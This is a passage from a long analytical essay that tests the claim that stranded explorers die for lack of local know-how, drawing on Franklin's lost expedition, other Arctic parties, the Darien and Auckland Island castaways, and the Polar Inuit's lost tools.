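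The cut of the clothes mattered as much as the material. A parka was bell-shaped and made of many pieces. It held warm air around the body, but pushing back the hood let out moisture that would otherwise have soaked into the fur and frozen. The hood was edged with wolverine fur, which was easy to clear of frost. Bayne describes two layers of jackets, trousers, boots and gloves, the inner with the fur facing in and the outer with the fur facing out. Boyd and colleagues count five layers on the feet: fur-lined stockings, two more pairs with the fur outside, boots, and short double-soled overboots.

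A ship's crew could have done much of this. Sailors could sew, and they had steel needles, but getting enough skins was difficult. If a double suit with bedding took only five skins, which is probably too few, 105 men needed more than 500 caribou in a single autumn. They also had to know in September that they would want the skins in January. The Netsilik solved this by dividing the labour. Some people killed the animals during the few weeks when the fur was right, and others made the hides into clothes before the cold came. Even one visit to a Netsilik camp would have shown the sailors what to aim for.

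Peglar was wearing a blue cloth jacket, a double-breasted waistcoat, a silk neckerchief and a greatcoat when he died. National Geographic's *DNA reveals 4 lost men from the doomed Franklin polar expedition* explains that these were a steward's clothes, which is why researchers long doubted that the body was his. George Lyon, a naval officer who had spent two winters near Inuit in the 1820s and had worn both wool and skin garments, guessed that skins were ten times warmer, though less comfortable.

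Clothing made it possible to hunt seals, the main winter food. Seals breathe air, so when the sea begins to freeze, each seal claws several holes in the ice and keeps them open as the ice thickens. Each hole widens into a cone-shaped chamber below, and snow hides it from above. The Netsilik camped on the sea ice near such holes, in places with enough snow to muffle their footsteps.

In Boyd and colleagues' account of the hunt, the hunter carried a harpoon about a metre and a half long, with shafts of antler and a point of hard polar bear bone at the butt. He used the butt to break the icy crust over a hole, then smelled the inside to tell whether a seal still used it. He felt out the shape of the chamber with a long, curved piece of antler to learn what angle to strike from. He covered most of the hole with snow again and tethered a bit of down over the remaining gap. Then he stood still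 in the dark, sometimes for hours.

When a seal came up to breathe, the down moved, and the hunter drove the harpoon into the hole with his whole weight without seeing the animal. The harpoon head was designed to come off the shaft inside the seal and turn sideways so it could not pull out. A braided sinew line ran from the head to the hunter's hand, and he held on until the seal tired and he could haul it onto the ice.

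Hunters worked in teams because each seal used several breathing holes. A man alone at one hole might wait all day while the seal breathed at another. If companions watched the neighbouring holes, the seal would eventually come up at one of them, and everyone ate from the catch.

Franklin's men had some relevant skills. Several had sailed on whaling ships and knew how to handle a harpoon and line, and the crews were large enough to watch many seal breathing holes. They also had guns, which worked better on caribou than any bow. But a gun is of little use at a breathing hole, because the hunter cannot see what he is shooting at and has no line to hold a dead seal. The small details were probably the hardest to discover unaided: the holes were there under the snow, footsteps scared the seals away, and a bit of down could show when a seal was breathing. Each is easy to understand once pointed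 out. A clever sailor might have worked out one or two, but he had to get them all right on the same day to catch a seal, and he could not tell from a failed hunt which one he had got wrong.

Seals also provided fuel for melting drinking water. For most of the year the only fresh water was in snow and ice, and the island had no trees to burn. The Netsilik melted it over soapstone lamps that burned seal fat with a moss wick. Once the sailors left their stoves behind, a party that could not catch seals would soon lack water as well as food.

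### The causes of death

For many years, lead poisoning was the best-known explanation of the disaster. In the 1980s the anthropologist Owen Beattie and his team exhumed the three men who had died at Beechey Island, whose bodies had been preserved by permafrost. The team found signs of pneumonia and tuberculosis, as well as high levels of lead in the men's tissue and hair and in bones from King William Island. By 1991 they had matched the isotopes in this lead to those in the solder of the expedition's food tins. Lead damages the nerves and impairs judgement, so it seemed to explain both the deaths and some odd decisions, such as hauling heavy boats loaded with useless items.

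Inuit bones are a poor baseline for judging the lead in the bones of Franklin's men, because Inuit did not drink from lead pipes or eat from pewter and lead-glazed dishes, as British sailors did all their lives. Artificial Wasteland's *Compared With Whom*, a web page that reworks the published measurements, reports that nine Franklin bones from one site hold about twenty times as much lead as the bones of nineteenth-century Inuit. But they hold only about a quarter more than the bones of 23 men buried decades earlier at the Royal Navy's hospital in Antigua, measured by the same method.

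With so few bones, a difference of a quarter could easily be due to chance. Of the 28,048,800 ways to pick nine men from the combined 32, 18.5 percent give a group with at least as much lead as Franklin's men had. By the usual statistical standards, that is no evidence of a difference. The lead may still have harmed Franklin's men, since the men in Antigua died in a hospital and may have been poisoned too. But naval crews with about as much lead in them did not normally all die.

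The isotope match is also weaker evidence than it seemed that the lead came from the solder. Bone takes up lead over many years, so most of the lead Beattie's team measured there could have been present before the men sailed. If the solder came from the same British ores as the pipes and dishes at home, lead from either source would match.

Jennie Christensen and colleagues examined nails from John Hartnell, one of the men buried at Beechey Island. A fingernail takes several months to grow out, so it keeps a rough record of what was in the body during that time. Hartnell's lead levels were unremarkable until the last weeks of his life, when his wasting body probably released lead stored in his bones. This is hard to reconcile with the high lead in the men's hair, unless some of that lead came from outside the body. The researchers also found a severe shortage of zinc, which the immune system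 needs, and suggested that it had left him less able to resist tuberculosis. Hartnell died in January 1846, after less than eight months at sea, so his nails are good evidence about his own health but much weaker evidence about men who died two or more years later.

Bayne thinks scurvy was certainly widespread by 1848, since the men had spent three winters on naval rations and their lime juice was losing its strength. An Inuit woman who had met some of the survivors recalled thin men with dry, hard, black mouths, which could describe scurvy. Scurvy causes bleeding under the surface of bone, which can leave traces, but Simon Mays and colleagues found no convincing case when they re-examined the skeletal evidence. This doesn't rule scurvy out, because a man who had it for only his last few months might die without any visible change to his skeleton.

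The evidence is strongest for starvation. Anne Keenleyside and colleagues reported in 1997 that 92 of nearly 400 bones from a site at Erebus Bay had cut marks, in a pattern that fits the removal of flesh. This confirmed Inuit reports of cannibalism. One of the bodies was Fitzjames's, who had helped write the second message. The University of Waterloo reports no such marks on the bones of the four men identified in 2026, so their companions either did not eat everyone who died there or left no trace on these bones.

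The evidence suggests that illness killed many of the first 24 men to die, and that hunger, cold and exhaustion, probably along with scurvy, killed most of the rest. Local know-how would have helped with most of this. Fresh seal or caribou meat contains plenty of zinc, and it prevents scurvy when eaten raw or lightly cooked. But local know-how would not have cured tuberculosis, so some of the crew would probably have died on King William Island even if they had been expert hunters.

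### Whether the land could have fed 105 men

The harbour whose Inuit name means "lots of fat" is on the south-east coast of King William Island. The sailors landed in the north-west and walked down the west side. Bayne describes the west and south coasts as having no people or even animals, and Inuit went there only in small parties to hunt seals. Inuit prized metal and wood, yet McClintock found the sailors' clothes and equipment largely undisturbed eleven years later, which suggests that very few people had passed that way.

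The size of the party made things worse. When the explorer Knud Rasmussen counted the Netsilik in 1923, he found 259 of them, spread over an area much larger than the island. If there were about as many in 1848, Franklin's men increased the number of people to feed in the region by two-fifths, and the newcomers were all grown men doing very heavy work. The Netsilik had little food to spare. Although they had practised the skills since childhood, Rasmussen's hosts told him of winters when the sealing failed and families starved.

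In the summer of 1831, Inuit on the Boothia Peninsula, just east of King William Island, supplied John Ross's expedition with 2,800 salmon during the yearly run. The previous summer's fish had weighed about five pounds each. If the 1831 fish weighed the same, the entire catch would have fed Franklin's 105 men for less than four weeks at five pounds of whole fish a day for each man, a modest ration for someone hauling a sledge. They would then have needed other food until the next year's run.

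About a hundred Inuit settled beside Ross in January 1830 and got through the winter on seals and stored food. Bayne takes this as the most that the land could support in one place, and many of the hundred were children. Still, a group of roughly this size could live in the region if its members knew how and moved when the seals grew scarce. A party of 105 would have had better prospects still if it had split into groups of ten or fifteen and spread out along several coasts, and small groups would have been easier for the Inuit to help.

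The party's size is a strong objection to the claim that all 105 men could have lived off the island as they found it, but it explains less well why nobody survived. As men died, the party shrank to a handful, which the land could have fed. By then, however, the survivors were starving and many days' walk from the nearest settlement. The men may have become too weak to hunt before the party was small enough for the island to feed. In that case, the disaster would tell us little about what a dozen healthy men could have worked out by themselves.

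Franklin's expedition therefore fits the premise about the land less well than Burke and Wills's. Unlike the Yandruwandha, the hunters who met Franklin's men lacked the means to feed them, however friendly they were.

### Whether the crews refused Inuit methods

Janice Cavell's *Going native in the north* (2009) challenges the claim, made in many retellings, that the British died because they thought it beneath them to live like "Esquimaux". No detailed records of the expedition have been found, so there is no direct evidence of what its members thought about Inuit methods or whether they tried them. Cavell therefore studied what British newspapers and magazines published during the search for Franklin, between 1848 and 1859. The writers had to guess how the missing men might be living, and their guesses show what seemed acceptable at the time. In the early 1850s the great majority believed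 that Franklin's men had adopted the Inuit way of life in order to survive. Cavell concludes that doing so in an emergency carried no stigma.

That is good evidence against a blanket cultural taboo, but weaker evidence about the crews. A journalist in London could approve of eating raw seal without having to eat any, and hopeful writers had good reason to imagine the men alive in snow houses. John Ross, who admired the Inuit and was eager to learn from them, could not get his sailors to eat seal until they were close to starving.

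The evidence the crews left behind is also ambiguous. Bayne notes that they hauled heavy sledges without dogs, abandoned piles of woollen clothing and at least two shotguns, and do not appear to have built snow huts. But snow huts melt, so the lack of remains doesn't show that the crews built none. Gore's party, or another like it, had shot game at a camp near the northern tip of the island and left furs there as well as blankets, so at least some of the men had game and furs to supplement the ship's stores and wool.

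The crews also had practical reasons for learning little from the Inuit, whatever they thought of them. They had no interpreter and no senior officer fluent in Inuktitut. Two officers had compiled a list of useful words in Greenland, but it was hardly enough for learning to hunt seals. Crozier had spent two winters near Inuit as a young man, and Thomas Blanky, the ice master of *Terror*, had been with Ross, but Blanky may have been dead by 1848. The ships were stuck off a coast where few people lived, and the villagers who had befriended Ross were some ten days' journey away.

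Cavell's point both supports and complicates the lost explorer argument. It supports Boyd and colleagues by making it less likely that the crews refused to learn out of pride. If they had refused, their deaths would not be evidence of the limits of intelligence, because they would never have applied theirs to the problem. But Boyd and colleagues also write that stranded explorers typically fail "despite desperate efforts and ample learning time", and nobody has evidence that Franklin's men made such efforts. They may have spent months at the breathing holes and caught nothing, or they may never have tried because they trusted that the ice would release them. Only the first would test whether capable people can work out Arctic hunting for themselves.

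The archaeology is another reason to be cautious about treating the disaster as the inevitable result of British culture. If some of the crew did return to the ships and sail or drift south in them, they were still improvising long after most retellings treat them as doomed. The outcome also depended a good deal on the ice and on choices the men could have made differently. Bayne argues that they should have gone clockwise round the north of the island, where Ross's nephew James had shot game and where they would have come within reach of Inuit settlements. Beyond those lay an old dump of naval stores and waters that whaling ships visited. He admits that the distance was great, the stores were depleted and ice might have blocked the last stretch.

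A defender of the argument can accept all of this. If the ice had broken up in the summer of 1847, the ships might have sailed on and most of the men might have returned to England, but they would not have learned any more about hunting seals.

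## Expeditions that learned from local people and expeditions that did not

Burke, Wills and Franklin appear in this literature because they died, but deaths alone cannot show that local know-how would have saved anyone. Suppose 100 expeditions set out. Eighty learn nothing from local people, twenty learn a great deal, and one in ten of each kind ends in disaster. Learning made no difference to the chance of disaster, yet eight of the ten disasters happened to expeditions that learned nothing. Someone who studied only the disasters would see a strong link between learning nothing and disaster. To test whether that link is real, they would also have to count the expeditions that came home and find out what those had learned.

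Famous survivors are a biased sample, because writers remember the ones who dressed in furs and befriended the Inuit. Other crews survived without doing either. William Edward Parry of the Royal Navy spent the winter of 1819 at Melville Island, far to the north-west of King William Island, with no Inuit within reach. His two ships carried plenty of food, and he sailed home the next year. A crew with a well-stocked ship can survive for a year or two without local knowledge, so parties that stayed for several winters or travelled far from a ship are more useful comparisons.

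Four Arctic parties fit that description and also learned from Inuit: those led by John Ross, John Rae, the US Army lieutenant Frederick Schwatka and the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen.

| Party | Size | Stay | Deaths | Local help | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, 1829–33 | 23 | Four winters | 3 | Inuit supplied furs and fish and taught trapping | Stores from a wrecked ship; open water in 1833 |
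| Rae, 1846–47 | About 12 | One winter | None | Inuit interpreters; snow houses | Years of hunting and winter travel |
| Schwatka, 1878–80 | 4, with more than a dozen Inuit on the main journey | Two winters | None | Inuit companions hunted, drove dogs and sewed | Modern rifles |
| Amundsen, 1903–06 | 7 | Three winters | 1 | Netsilik clothing and snow houses | Food for several years; a sound ship |

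### John Ross's four winters

Ross's expedition is the closest comparison to Franklin's, because ice trapped both in the same region less than twenty years apart. Felix Booth, a gin distiller, paid for a small paddle steamer, the *Victory*, and three years' supplies. On the way south the crew took on more food at Fury Beach, where Parry's men had unloaded a wrecked ship in 1825. They anchored 300 miles further on, off the Boothia Peninsula.

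The Rosses were unusually well placed to learn from the Inuit. Ross's nephew James, the second-in-command, had taught himself Inuktitut and dog-sledging during two winters near Inuit with Parry. One of the women who came to the *Victory* in January 1830 had met Parry's ships. The ship's carpenter greatly improved relations by making a wooden leg for a man named Tullahiu, whom a polar bear had maimed. So the crew survived partly because British sailors had passed knowledge from one expedition to the next.

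Bayne sorts what Ross's crew adopted from the Inuit into clothing, diet, shelter and transport. The crew bought their clothing, and within six weeks of first meeting the Inuit, Ross expected to have enough furs to last a long time, some as finished jackets and trousers and some as skins. By the fourth winter the clothes were too worn for outdoor work. Either nobody on board had learned to make new ones or the men could not get the skins.

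Ross's crew depended on the Inuit for food at first. In April 1831 the Inuit brought 250 pounds of fish, which gave the whole crew fresh food for 14 days. Ross thought that oil and fatty meat were "the true secret of life in these frozen countries", but his men were less enthusiastic. The Inuit left that August, and the ship's next harbour was beyond their range, so the crew spent the last two winters alone. They got some of their food by trapping, which they had learned from the Inuit. In the fourth winter they still had flour and preserved vegetables from Fury Beach, but nearly all their meat was fox, along with two bears and a seal that James shot.

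James's Inuit guides could build a snow house in 30 to 45 minutes. The Rosses never mastered this, but they understood that snow keeps heat in, and they piled it over frames of spars and canvas that sheltered up to 14 men. At Fury Beach they built a house the same way and added more snow as the temperature fell to −35 °C. They also had coal from the wreck.

They were least successful with dogs. In 1830 James drove eight of them 200 miles to King William Island in 13 days, without a guide, and only two were alive when he got back to the ship. He did not know that sledge dogs need a day of rest after every four days of travel. After that the men pulled the sledges themselves, sometimes with dogs to help.

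The crew had a fluent speaker and friendly teachers, but after less than a year of total contact they still could not build a snow house or manage a dog team properly. This supports Boyd and colleagues' view that such skills are hard to acquire, and they would surely be harder to invent. But it also shows that outsiders did not need every Inuit skill to stay alive. Bought furs, fox traps and a rough grasp of insulation were enough as long as they had flour.

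Luck also played a large part. In spring 1832 the crew abandoned the *Victory* and hauled supplies 200 miles north to the boats at Fury Beach, but ice blocked the way out. They went back for a fourth winter, in which most of them, including Ross, developed scurvy and the carpenter died of it. The next summer the ice opened. The boats covered 72 miles in one day with a good wind, and in August they met a whaling ship whose mate believed Ross had died two years earlier. One more summer of ice would probably have killed most of the party, and Ross might now be a standard example of a lost explorer despite everything he had learned.

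The death rates call for similar caution, because the numbers are small. After three winters, two of Ross's 23 men had died, or 9 percent, both of diseases they had brought from England. Franklin's crews had lost 24 of 129 men, or 19 percent, when they left their ships, also after three winters. Two more deaths among Ross's men would have almost closed the gap. The great difference came afterwards, when Ross's men walked towards a known store of food and Franklin's did not.

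### Rae, Schwatka and Amundsen

John Rae travelled without a ship to fall back on. He was a surgeon from Orkney who had spent ten years at a Hudson's Bay Company post, where he became an expert hunter and snowshoe walker. In 1846 he took about a dozen men to Repulse Bay, south-east of the Boothia Peninsula, and they wintered there, living largely on what they shot and caught. The Inuit taught Rae to build snow houses, and he lived in them when he wintered there again in 1853. Bayne notes that he always took a small party and an Inuit interpreter.

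Rae's success is hard to attribute to any single cause. Two or three good hunters can feed a dozen people, but they could not have fed Franklin's 105 men. Rae also arrived with a decade of experience in cold country that no naval officer had, and he had learned some of his skills from Cree hunters.

Schwatka went to King William Island to look for Franklin's records. In April 1879 he left Hudson Bay with three other outsiders and more than a dozen Inuit men, women and children. One of the Inuit, Ipiirvik, had earlier travelled with the American explorer Charles Francis Hall. The party took about a month's food and plenty of ammunition, and lived mainly on game, including more than 500 caribou. The journey lasted nearly a year and covered some 3,000 miles, and nobody died.

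Schwatka's party of fewer than twenty spent the summer of 1879 on the same coasts where Franklin's men had starved. A group that size could therefore feed itself there for a season, although Bayne describes those coasts as empty. This supports the premise that the land could have fed the explorers, at least a small group in summer. But Schwatka's rifles fired much faster than Franklin's muzzle-loading guns, and his party could keep moving to find game.

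Schwatka's party also got its local know-how differently from Ross's. Its four outsiders did not have to master Inuit skills, because most of their travelling companions had grown up using those skills. Robert Peary relied on local people in the same way, but on a much larger scale, for his attempts on the North Pole in 1905 and 1908. Each time he took some twenty Inughuit families, nearly a quarter of the population of north-western Greenland, to his base on Ellesmere Island. The men hunted and drove sledges, and the women sewed the fur clothing everyone depended on. Such expeditions are strong evidence that the know-how was valuable, but they show little about how fast a newcomer could learn it.

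Amundsen set out to learn from local people. In 1903 he sailed down the eastern side of King William Island, the route that Franklin missed, and anchored at Uqsuqtuuq, the island's main harbour. He and his six men stayed for two winters. Netsilik families camped nearby, traded with them, and taught them to build snow houses and dress in caribou skins. One of the seven died of an illness during a third winter further west, and the other six completed the Northwest Passage in 1906.

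Amundsen had food for several years and a ship that could still sail, so his men could practise building snow houses and return to the ship if they failed. Burke and Wills were already half-starved when they began living off the land at Cooper Creek. Spare food keeps a party alive longer and also gives it more time to learn. Well-supplied parties would therefore tend to be both more skilled and more likely to survive even if the skills did nothing to help, so a simple comparison of learners and non-learners will exaggerate the value of learning.

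One way to address this is to compare the same kind of people before and after they adopt a single local technique. The Fort Conger website, about the exploration of northern Ellesmere Island, gives an approximate example. In 1898 a Dr William Wakeham said that deaths among European whalers on Baffin Island had fallen dramatically, which he attributed to "native clothing". His remark is an impression rather than a count, and by then the whalers also employed Inuit to hunt for them. The remark is still useful because whalers came back year after year, whereas each famous expedition happened only once.

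### Franklin's first journey overland

Contact with local people did not guarantee survival either, as Franklin had found out twenty-five years before his last voyage. From 1819 to 1822 he led an overland expedition to map the Arctic coast of Canada. He had an Inuit interpreter named Augustus and an agreement with Akaitcho, a leader of the Yellowknives, who hunted there. Eleven of the 20 men still died through starvation, murder and cannibalism, according to Jacob's *Catastrophes with Consequences* (2023), though Bayne puts the number at 12.

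Franklin's party was short of supplies from the start, partly because the two fur companies that had promised help were feuding. Akaitcho had heard from traders that Franklin was short of money and equipment, and would not help with the hunting until he was guaranteed payment. Franklin still pressed on in the summer of 1821 and turned back only in August. The men ran out of food on the return march. Akaitcho's people, who had the skills the party needed, were not with them, so Franklin and a few others went ahead to get help from Akaitcho.

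Franklin went back in 1825 with better supplies and more careful plans. His men stayed healthy and mapped more than 1,000 miles of coast. The leader was the same and, in Bayne's account, so was the interpreter. The main change seems to be that Franklin had learned from his own mistakes. This was individual learning, and it concerned boats, food and timing more than any Inuit craft. A party that carried enough food could get by without much local skill.

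### Isaac Strain in Darien, 1854

Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, finds the same pattern in a tropical forest. In 1854 Isaac Strain, a lieutenant in the US Navy, led a party of 27 into Darien, in what is now eastern Panama, to look for a canal route to the Pacific. In Henrich's account, the men were experienced frontiersmen who ignored advice from the Cuna (now usually Guna), the Indigenous people of the area. They ran short of food and their fishhook broke. They tried and failed to make the spears, hooks, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day. When the party split up, the groups fired guns to signal to one another, but nobody heard the shots. The Cuna signalled with drums and other low-pitched sounds, which carry further through trees.

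The men repeatedly fell ill from eating toxic plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Most survived on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth and made them badly constipated. According to Henrich, six men died, and a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the other 21.

Jacob counts nine dead instead of six. More importantly, Henrich writes that the men "arrived with ample supplies", but Jacob reports that Strain packed rations for only about ten days. Strain expected a short walk because two British promoters, Edward Cullen and Lionel Gisborne, claimed to have found trails through the wilderness. They later formed a canal company, so they had an interest in making the route sound easy. British maps also showed a gap in the mountains where a canal could go, but no such gap existed.

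If Jacob is right about the rations, the case is weaker evidence that intelligence fails even with enough time and equipment. The men were in the forest for about two months, hungry for most of it, and spent much of that time cutting a path or looking for a river that would take them out. At the beginning, they most needed an accurate description of the terrain, which any Cuna guide could have given them. This was local know-how but hardly cumulative culture, since nobody needed generations to work it out.

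The fishhook is better evidence for Henrich's argument. Strain's men had used a hook and knew exactly what they wanted to make, but they could not make a working one from materials in the forest. They also needed to know which materials to choose and how to shape them, which people usually learn from someone who has done it before.

The Cuna are much better evidence that people could eat well in Darien than the howler and spider monkeys that Henrich also cites to show the forest was habitable. Howler monkeys live largely on leaves that people cannot digest, and spider monkeys reach fruit high in the canopy. The rescue also shows the value of local help, since the rescuers were outsiders too and travelled safely through the same country in the same season. But they were healthy and supported by a ship, the *Virago*, so Cuna skill was not their only advantage.

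### Government and private expeditions

The economist Jonathan Karpoff (2001), in *Public versus Private Initiative in Arctic Exploration*, compared 35 government and 57 private expeditions that went to the Arctic between 1818 and 1909 to look for the Northwest Passage, the North Pole or other major discoveries. His list includes successes as well as disasters, which removes the worst of the selection bias. Private expeditions made most of the major discoveries. Government expeditions had more money but lost more ships and more men, and their crews were in poorer health.

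A 1999 University of Washington news release gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered one fewer private expedition. An average of 5.9 men died on each government expedition and 0.9 on each private one. Among expeditions that went by ship, more than half of the government ones lost a ship, compared with fewer than a quarter of the private ones. Among expeditions that lasted more than a year, debilitating scurvy struck 47 percent of the government ones and 13 percent of the private ones.

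The difference in deaths between government and private expeditions is less impressive than it looks. The 35 government expeditions lost an average of 5.9 men each, or about 207 in total, and 129 of those died on Franklin's last expedition. Without it, the government average falls to about 2.3. Government crews also tended to be larger. If they were six or seven times the size of private crews, they would lose about 5.9 men for every 0.9 lost on private expeditions, even if each man faced the same risk.

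The figures for scurvy and lost ships are more robust, because Franklin's expedition counts only once in each. Expedition size still matters a little, since governments often sent two ships together and so had two chances of losing one. But size alone seems unlikely to make scurvy more than three times as common.

Most men on Arctic expeditions in this period came home, but most of them had food with them and were never stranded, so their survival does not refute Boyd and colleagues' claim about how stranded explorers typically fare.

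Karpoff blamed the government expeditions' worse results on leadership structures, slow adaptation to new information and perverse incentives. He concluded that harder objectives and differences in nationality or available technology did not explain the gap. Governments usually appointed the leaders of their expeditions, and he found that these men were much less enthusiastic about the Arctic than private leaders were. In their diaries they described a desolate wasteland, while private leaders wrote about the music of the grinding ice.

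Governments also tended to give expedition leaders plans made by other people. Adolphus Greely's superiors in the US Army gave him, a lieutenant, a complete plan that included orders to abandon his northern base at a fixed time. He obeyed, ran out of food on the retreat, and had lost 19 of his 25 men by the time rescuers arrived in 1884. Karpoff attributes the deaths to the orders. Greely's party included two skilled hunters from Greenland, who both died too, so local know-how could not make up for a bad plan in a place with little game.

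Greely's case supports Karpoff's explanation as a rival to the lack of local know-how, but in Karpoff's example of slow adaptation the two explanations fit together. By 1875, decades of exploration had shown the advantages of dogsleds and snowshoes. The British naval expedition that George Nares led that year ignored this evidence and followed military regulations, according to the University of Washington, and it did miserably in the field. A photograph on the Fort Conger website shows its members in standard-issue wool, cotton and canvas. Here Karpoff's theory explains why the party lacked local know-how. It also fits Cavell's argument in *Going native in the north* that the British attached no stigma to Inuit ways, since regulations and habit can keep a navy from adopting a better method even if nobody in it looks down on the people who invented it.

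The cases in this section cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes came from learning from local people and how much came from private backing. Ross, Schwatka and Amundsen relied mainly on private money, and Rae worked for a company, while Franklin, Strain and Greely all served governments. The parties that learned most from local people were therefore also those Karpoff would expect to be better run. A fairer test would compare private expeditions that adopted Inuit clothing and food with private expeditions that did not, and make the same comparison among government expeditions.

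Karpoff's findings pose a problem for the lost explorer argument even where they confirm the value of local know-how. Earlier explorers had already described the dogsled and the snowshoe, so Nares's men did not have to invent either. Their failure therefore does not test what capable people can work out for themselves.

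## People with nobody to learn from: castaways, isolated communities and first settlers

Nares's men could have copied the dogsled, and Franklin's might have learned to hunt seals if more Inuit had lived nearby. Castaways on an uninhabited island have nobody to copy, so they seem to offer a more direct test of individual learning, although they still bring knowledge they got from other people. A sailor who builds a boat there, for example, is reasoning on the spot but also using carpentry he learned from others.

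### Two wrecks on Auckland Island

Auckland Island is cold and stormy, and lies about 400 kilometres south of Stewart Island, New Zealand. Two ships ran onto its rocks in 1864, just over four months apart. The two groups of survivors lived at opposite ends of the island and never met. New Zealand Geographic's *A tale of two shipwrecks* asks whether luck or leadership explains why the groups fared so differently.

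The schooner *Grafton* struck on 3 January, and all five men aboard got ashore. Eighteen and a half months later, three of them set out for Stewart Island in the ship's canoe, which they had rebuilt, and arrived after five days at sea. The other two were also saved, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. The *Invercauld* hit the northern cliffs on 11 May, and 19 of its crew of 25 reached the beach. Only three were still alive a year later, when a leaking Portuguese ship happened to come in for shelter.

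By early March the *Grafton* men had a hut with a hearth, a chimney and a cot for each man. They lived mainly on sea lions, mussels and fish. When no rescuers came, François Raynal, who had organised the voyage, proposed that they build a ship. He set up a forge, made pincers to hold the hot iron, and hammered out 50 nails a night. The men soon realised that a new ship would take at least 18 months, so they raised the sides of the canoe instead and gave it a deck. They sealed the seams with lime and seal oil and cut a mast from one of the *Grafton*'s spars.

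The lessons they had to learn from the island were fairly simple. They found that the peaty ground would burn and that killing a sea lion took good aim more than force. Sea lions come ashore, and a hunter who misses knows it at once. But a man who waited at a seal's breathing hole and caught nothing could not tell what he had done wrong, and Wills ate nardoo for weeks before it did him noticeable harm.

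Most of the skill that went into the boat came from elsewhere. Raynal had spent 11 years in Australia looking for gold, and the NZ Herald traces his survival skills to the goldfields. Thomas Musgrave, the captain, could navigate. Smithing, boatbuilding and navigation are cumulative culture but not local know-how, because they work on almost any coast. The *Grafton* case is therefore good evidence that capable people can sometimes do without local know-how, but not that they can do without inherited knowledge.

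The *Invercauld*'s crew also had inherited skills, and their carpenter was among those who reached the beach. But the sea had smashed their ship, and they saved only a few pounds of biscuit and salt pork. The cook burned his matches while trying to dry them. By the end of May, less than three weeks after the ship struck, nine of the 19 men were dead, having had hardly any time to learn anything. The *Grafton*, by contrast, stayed wedged near the shore, where her men could strip her of canvas, rope, planks and tools. They also had 150 pounds of biscuit and flour, a gun, and several months to prepare for winter.

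Leadership probably mattered too. The *Grafton* men elected Musgrave as their leader, wrote rules on a page of his Bible and read them aloud every Sunday. They took turns cooking and taught one another. The *Invercauld*'s captain, George Dalgarno, seemed too shocked to give orders, and his officers expected the ship's boys to fetch their water and shell their limpets. Robert Holding, an ordinary seaman, did much to keep the others looking for food. When the *Invercauld* men found Hardwicke, a settlement abandoned 12 years earlier, most of them waited there for its owners. The historian Joan Druett thinks they would have done better to search its overgrown gardens and use the thatch to improve their shelter.

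We can't know how many lives better leadership would have saved, because the crews also differed in what they salvaged, the season when they landed and the number of men they had to feed. Much of the story comes from Raynal and Holding, who both come out well in their own accounts. There is also selection bias, since writers return to these two wrecks because the contrast is so striking. Te Ara lists 11 known wrecks on New Zealand's subantarctic islands between 1833 and 1908, nine of which left castaways, and an unknown number of other ships vanished with everyone aboard.

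### Four Russians on Svalbard

A party of Russian hunters survived much longer in a harsher place. In 1743 four of them went ashore on an island in eastern Svalbard to look for a hut, and by the next morning their ship had gone. They had a musket with 12 charges, an axe, a knife, a kettle and some flour. When the powder ran out, they hammered spearheads out of iron they found in driftwood. They killed a polar bear with the spears, used its sinew to string a bow, and then lived on reindeer, bear and fox. Three of the four were alive when a ship found them in 1749. Pierre Louis Le Roy questioned the survivors in St Petersburg and published their story in 1766.

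These men were ingenious, but they mostly used their ingenuity to make familiar weapons from unfamiliar materials. They also had local know-how, even though nobody lived on the island. Svalbard was less foreign to them than King William Island was to Franklin's sailors, because Russians from the White Sea coast had long hunted there and one of the four had already spent several winters in the archipelago. He told the others to ward off scurvy by eating scurvy grass and raw frozen meat and by drinking warm reindeer blood. The one who died had scurvy and, according to Le Roy, could not bring himself to drink the blood.

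Their survival counts against the idea that stranded parties nearly always die without help from local people. But they had a good deal of inherited knowledge, so survival could still depend on it.

### The tools the Polar Inuit lost

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in north-western Greenland, farther north than any other Indigenous people. Boyd and colleagues treat Inughuit history as a second natural experiment alongside the lost explorers. In their account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make the community's more complex tools. The survivors customarily buried the dead with their possessions, so they also lost the tools they might have copied.

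The American explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered among the Polar Inuit, Kane in 1853 and Hayes in 1861. They found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Without these tools, people could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char that filled the local streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept other Inuit warm. Migrants from the Baffin Island region brought the tools back in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

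The Polar Inuit were at home in the Arctic, so their case avoids several objections to the explorer stories, such as that Franklin's men were too proud to live like Inuit, too new to the Arctic to know what they needed, or too hopeful of rescue to try. The Polar Inuit already sewed skins, made harpoons and hunted on sea ice, so they had to reinvent only a few tools rather than a whole way of life. According to Boyd and colleagues, the group remembered kayaks, leisters and bows, but did not know how to make them and could not recreate them in some 40 years. If so, people can want a tool, know that it is possible and have most of the related skills, and still fail to invent it.

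Boyd and colleagues also note that Polar Inuit kayaks around 1900 looked more like the large, broad kayaks of Baffin Island than the slim ones of West Greenland. This suggests that the builders copied what the migrants showed them rather than reviving a design of their own.

The evidence for this history is weaker than the usual summary implies. According to LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, the Polar Inuit had already lost their kayaks and bows when John Ross made the first recorded European contact with them in 1818. An epidemic in the 1820s therefore cannot have caused the loss. LeMoine and Darwent think many factors shaped the culture that explorers later described, including epidemics and the colder climate of the Little Ice Age. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, still consider a massive epidemic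 the likely cause of the lost tools, but they place the loss "some generations back". The historian Kenn Harper writes in *Taissumani, July 10* that the reasons are not known.

An earlier date both strengthens and weakens Boyd and colleagues' argument. The Polar Inuit would have gone without the tools for at least 44 years, which gave them even longer to reinvent them. But by the 1850s perhaps nobody alive had ever seen a kayak in use, and people who know a boat only from stories have much less to work from than people who once paddled one. The ethnographer Erik Holtved, who lived in the district in the 1930s, says the tools had been "forgotten". In *Contributions to Polar Eskimo Ethnography* (1967), he describes meeting the oldest woman there, who was born in about 1851. She recalled that the migrants had brought kayaks on their sledges, but Holtved's introduction gives no sign that her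 own people had tried to build any.

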